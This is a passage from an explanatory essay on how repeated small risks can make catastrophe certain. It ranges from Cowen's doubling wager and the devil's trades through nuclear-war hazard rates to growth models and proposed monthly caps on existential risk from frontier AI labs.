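One reply is that the player should bind himself in advance. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that someone who faces infinitely many decisions can make each one rationally and still end in a disaster he could have avoided if he had been able to commit himself beforehand. A player who can lock the button after n plays escapes certain ruin. But no n is best, because by his own standard a larger n is always better. He also needs a lock he can't undo, because after n plays he will have as good a reason to continue as he had at the start.

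Physical limits might force the game to end. Cowen points out that the universe appears to contain a finite amount of matter and energy, which limits how many people there could be. After 233 doublings, a population of eight billion would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. If the game had to end there, a risk-neutral player would have a best plan, which would be to play all 233 times. The expected value would be about 100 Earths, and the chance that anyone survived would be less than one in 10^68.

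Some people accept this. The online essay *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* argues that there is no real paradox for anyone who fully accepts the premise, and that the gamble seems wrong only because human intuitions about such cases are terrible. Nobody does indeed have a feel for the difference between 10^20 and 10^30 happy worlds, and the position is consistent for a fixed number of plays. But it cannot extend to endless play, where the result is bad by the gambler's own standard, regardless of his intuitions.

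Another reply is to put a ceiling on value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the St Petersburg problem goes away if the sum of the utilities approaches a limit. A ceiling also stops Cowen's game. Playing n times can be worthwhile only if the prize is at least 1.96^n times as good as the present world, because the chance of getting it is 0.51^n. If the present world already has more than 51% of the greatest possible value, even one play is a mistake. If it has only a thousandth, the player should plan at most ten plays. A ceiling guarantees that the player stops, but it may allow a terrible risk first, since the world has only a one in 840 chance of surviving ten plays.

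Cowen objects that under a ceiling, the value of an extra happy life must eventually shrink to almost nothing. Discovering enough people on other planets would then make everyone on Earth nearly worthless, which is hard to believe. His earlier paper, *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996), considers moral theories that can rank all outcomes and that count total utility as one value among others, such as culture and dignity. Under these theories, if someone keeps adding utility to an otherwise dismal world, either the utility eventually outweighs everything else or further additions come to count for practically nothing.

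### The devil's trades

The trouble remains even with much better odds and a limited number of plays. In *St. Petersburg Demon*, an online thought experiment, a demon is about to create a universe with ten happy people and offers the player a throw of three dice. If all three are sixes, a chance of one in 216, the demon creates nobody. Any other result doubles the number of people, and the player may throw again. No existing person is at risk, and refusing the first throw would seem overcautious. But the chance that anyone will exist is about a half after 150 throws and about 1% after 1,000, and a player who never stops throwing ensures that there is nobody.

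The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas devised a finite series of trades. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism, calls a case of this kind Devil at Your Deathbed. A dying man holds a ticket that guarantees him one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving him ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 100 trades he has a 90% chance of 10^100 years. After 50,000 he has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works about once in 5 × 10^21 times, so he will almost certainly die that night.

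A man who maximises expected years of life is not helped by committing in advance, because he would commit to all 50,000 trades, each of which multiplies his expected years by 9.99. Anyone who wants to avoid the last ticket has to refuse some trade along the way or deny that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement.

Beckstead and Thomas proved that any theory of how to value such gambles must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. On a timid theory, avoiding a tiny drop in a prize's probability is sometimes better than increasing the prize, however large the increase. On a reckless theory, any sure good, however great, is worse than a minute chance of something vast enough. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before while the last is worse than the first. Someone who believed this would pay the devil to get his original ticket back, and could then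 start the trades again.

Risk neutrality is reckless, and putting a ceiling on value is timid. Timidity seems the easiest of the three to accept when the prize is a longer life for one person. A man who puts a ceiling on value must refuse to trade once the life on his ticket is at least 99.9% as good as the best possible, because no further gain could make up for the lower odds. Timidity is harder to accept when the prize is a population, because at the same point he would have to turn down ten times as many happy people to avoid a 0.1% drop in the chance of getting them.

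## From nuclear war to AI: when a repeated risk makes catastrophe certain

During the Cold War, many people thought the nuclear powers were playing a real, slower version of Cowen's game. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). For even a 99% chance of war in ten years, the chance each year would have to be very high, about 37%. A more careful version of the argument sets no deadline. If the chance of war is the same every year, however small, war will eventually happen with probability one.

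The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, who helped invent public-key cryptography, compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette in his 1980s essay *Nuclear War*. Someone who once a day spins and fires a revolver with 600 chambers and one bullet has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but he will certainly die if he never stops. Hellman counted small wars, computer faults and false alarms as pulls of the trigger. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He argued that war would remain inevitable even if the arsenals were frozen or halved, and that nations would have to stop threatening and fighting wars altogether. In a later exchange with the French philosopher Dupuy, Hellman pointed out that even a risk of one in 500 a year adds up to about one in six over a 90-year life.

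One objection, also in The Strategist, is that wars are not like coin flips. The fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made war less likely in 1963, so what happens in one year can change the odds for the next. That is true, but dependence between years does not by itself remove the certainty. Let p₁ be the chance of war in the first year, p₂ the chance of war in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of n years without war is then exactly

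(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

whether or not the years are independent. A frightening year helps only if it lowers the later risks, and lowers them enough.

### How fast the risk must fall

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that if the yearly chance of war falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever comes stays below 1, whatever the starting level. If the yearly chance does not fall, or if the proportion by which it falls shrinks at a constant rate, war is eventually certain. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third and so on. It levels off at about 0.36% a year, which is enough to make war certain.

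The Strategist quotes a more hopeful example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance that war ever happens is only 5%. If the risk instead halved each year, that chance would be only about 2%, even though the annual risk would never reach zero, as advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons sometimes point out.

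The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of surviving the period is e^(−H). Surviving forever therefore has a positive probability if the cumulative hazard over all time is finite, and probability zero if it is infinite. A yearly risk of p adds −log(1 − p) to H, which is very close to p when p is small. So as long as no single year's risk is 1, it is enough to check whether the yearly risks have a finite sum.

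| Yearly risk | Catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1%, falling by 2% of its level each year | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| 1% in year one, 1/2% in year two, 1/3% in year three, and so on | 5% | 7% | 100% |

A risk that starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year leaves about a 61% chance of surviving for ever. In the last row the risk also falls towards zero, and much faster at first, but catastrophe is eventually certain because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The cumulative chance of catastrophe would take about 7 × 10^29 years to reach one half. Anyone alive today should therefore prefer the last row to the one above it, because catastrophe is much less likely within their lifetime.

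Gamblers with good odds can escape ruin because their winnings build up a reserve, but a year without nuclear war adds no such reserve. Such a year improves the long-run odds only if people use it to make later years safer.

### Why a high risk can make safety work less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the greater the risk of extinction, the less it is worth to reduce it, though the opposite seems natural. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and nearly 1,000 at 0.1%.

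If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, the value of this century plus everything expected to follow, so the gain is fr × v/r, or fv. Halving the risk this century is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth a hundredth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%, because at the higher risk, a world that survives this century will probably not last long afterward.

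The result changes if the danger is confined to a limited period, called a time of perils. If a risk of 20% a century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the perilous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of dying every day. Someone who faces it for a weekend has good reason to spend a lot on safety, but someone who faces it for a year has less than one chance in 10^35 of surviving, whatever he does about today's risk.

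Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Some of them hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but he thinks these hopes lack detail. If a country with 5% of the world's population merged into a world government, the group it cares about would grow only twentyfold, and for China or India only about sixfold, which he considers far too little.

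His argument undercuts the claim that safety work is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty, though the work is still worth a lot, since half a century of everyone's lives is a great deal. The argument applies most strongly to protection that soon wears off. Cutting the risk from 20% to 2% in every century would be worth 45 centuries, and if the risk fell steeply enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite, the value in this model would have no limit.

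### Growth, stagnation and speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to hope for such a decline. They begin with state risk, danger that builds up with time spent at a level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a level where the hazard rate is 1% a year. The chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss) is 39% if this takes 50 years and 22% if it takes 25. Moving faster through every level therefore lowers the cumulative hazard if it is finite. If it is infinite and remains so at the faster speed, catastrophe is certain either way.

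Halting growth would keep the hazard rate at its present level forever, which would make catastrophe certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because the world would go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and if that happened enough times, one of them would end in war.

This model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. A second model does, because it lets society spend on safety. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the most that society could consume and x is the share it does consume. If α = 1 and β = 2, and A grows 16-fold while x falls from 1 to 1/8, consumption doubles and the hazard rate falls to a quarter of its original level. If A keeps growing at a steady rate and x keeps falling in the same pattern, the hazard rate falls exponentially and its total over all time is finite. People who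 are already rich gain little from consuming more and have more to lose, so a planner may find it worthwhile to give up consumption for safety even if he cares little about the distant future.

In this example, people give up seven eighths of what they could have consumed, and more later. Thorstad had criticised an earlier version of the model because it treated consumption as the source of danger, when most of the risk that worries people comes from technology. The newer version meets that criticism. He also objected that countries tend to spend too little on safety that benefits the whole world. The newer version does not address this objection, because it assumes a planner who allocates resources well.

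The case for speed also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and only dangerous technology can be accelerated. The hazard rate after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the world has a 14% chance of surviving forever, but if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero.

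Each advance to a new level also carries its own danger, called transition risk. If a dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, doing it sooner does not change that risk, and never doing it avoids the risk. Speed does harm if crowding experiments together makes them disproportionately more dangerous, a condition described in a newer version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Suppose that the transition risk of some advance adds 0.4 to the cumulative hazard if it takes 20 years, 0.2 if it takes 40 and 0.1 if it takes 80, and that state risk adds 0.005 a year until the advance is complete. The totals are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so 40 years is the safest. In their revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

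Whether stagnation is safer than a risky advance depends on how far ahead one looks. If a stagnant world had a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over a thousand years would be about 10%. For anyone who cares mainly about those thousand years, that is better than a single advance with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A temporary pause, unlike permanent stagnation, adds only a limited amount of state risk.

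### Many people taking small risks

A planner can weigh all the risks together, but in practice many people take them separately. In *The problem of collective ruin*, Rozendal (2020) uses the gambler's ruin to argue that each person may accept a small risk of existential catastrophe for a good expected return, and that together they may cause one. He compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each takes a little too much.

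Suppose that a project has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the world and otherwise adds 0.15% of the world's present value. A single project raises the expected value by about 0.05%, so it looks worthwhile. If a thousand people each carry out one such project, there is a 37% chance that the world survives and becomes 2.5 times as valuable, and a 63% chance that it is destroyed. The expected value is then 8% lower than if nobody had carried out a project. The gains add up, but each new project puts all the earlier gains at risk. A planner maximizing expected value would stop after about 333 projects.

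Rozendal advises against any action that might increase existential risk unless it has obvious benefits that outweigh the risk. In this example, the advice works only if each person also takes the other projects into account. The first 333 are worthwhile, but a person who looks only at his own project cannot tell whether it is one of them. Private profit makes the problem worse because the person who gains from a project bears only a small part of the loss if it goes wrong.

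### Kelly's rule and the whole world

In 2023 Scott Alexander applied Kelly's rule to AI on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thought excessive caution about nuclear power and new housing had done great harm, and he called technology in general a great bet. But he wrote that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%", and a Kelly bettor never stakes all his money on a bet he might lose, however good the odds.

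Some readers replied that AI research is many small bets, such as the chess program Stockfish and ChatGPT, and that a Kelly bettor would make a few, see how they turned out and then raise or lower his stakes. This is good advice when a failed project destroys only part of what is at stake, but a project that could cause extinction puts everything at stake. Ten projects that each carry a 1% risk of extinction have a combined risk of 9.6%, almost as much as one project with a 10% risk. Dividing the work makes it safer only if people learn enough from the early projects to reduce the risk of the later ones.

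Another reader argued that refusing a technology is the 100% bet because it is absolute, unlike research, which can proceed gradually. Abstaining is a gamble if the world faces other dangers that AI could reduce. But it doesn't stake everything the way risking an irreversible extinction does, because people who hold back this year can still go ahead next year if they survive.

Several readers also raised Samuelson's objection that Kelly's rule maximises expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility. Logarithmic utility fails here just as the growth rate failed for Cowen's wager. If extinction leaves the world with zero value, any option with any chance of extinction has an expected utility of minus infinity. Logarithmic utility could still favour a perfectly safe option, but none is available. AI might cause extinction, and without AI a nuclear war or an asteroid still might,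 so every option has the same expected utility.

Giving extinction a very low but finite utility would make it possible to rank the options again. The number chosen would then determine how much risk is acceptable, and Kelly's rule doesn't specify that number. Someone who cares only about survival could instead use the logarithm of the probability of survival, which is −H. This is finite over any finite period unless death is certain, and it is highest for the option with the lowest cumulative hazard, but it ignores every other benefit and harm. Alexander may well be right that people should be far more careful with AI than with nuclear power. If so, the reason is how likely and how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

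### A monthly cap on risk

By 2026, some proposals for slowing AI development specified how much risk was acceptable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested capping the existential risk that each leading company may incur, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes this proposal alongside the group's estimate that, with development at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything.

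If three companies operate at the cap for 18 months and their risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. If a catastrophe could come only from a failure that struck all three companies in the same month, the chance would be about 17%. Companies might well stay below the cap for much of the time. But a monthly cap does not limit the total risk, and if development took 30 months instead of 18, the chance with independent risks would rise to about 60%.

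Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its growing computing power among serving customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. Knowledge from safety research lowers all later hazards. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, following the AI Futures Project's worked example, which is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Half of this hazard is state risk and half is transition risk, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months.

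One policy in this model gives an 8% chance of catastrophe. The lab first devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. The 8% figure holds even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's main scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

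Gan presents these numbers as consequences of the group's judgments, not as estimates. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The benefit of delay depends on how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. At the productivity in his main scenario, safety research would need at least 17.2 months to bring the final AI's risk under his ceiling of about 1.6% a month per company. At less than 0.57 times that productivity, no policy could meet the ceiling within the 30 months he allows. Delay helps in this model for the same reason that lopsided acceleration hurts in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, because safety improves with time while dangerous technology is held back. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add state risk.

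The companies also have reasons not to wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three have at stake. Each lab gains from finishing first and bears only part of the hazard its speed adds, much as in Rozendal's problem. In the model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend development to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way.

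Both models include no risk after AI surpasses human experts, because they assume that an AI still under control at that point could help make its successors safe. If a hazard rate of even 0.1% a month remained, the chance of survival would halve about every 58 years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.
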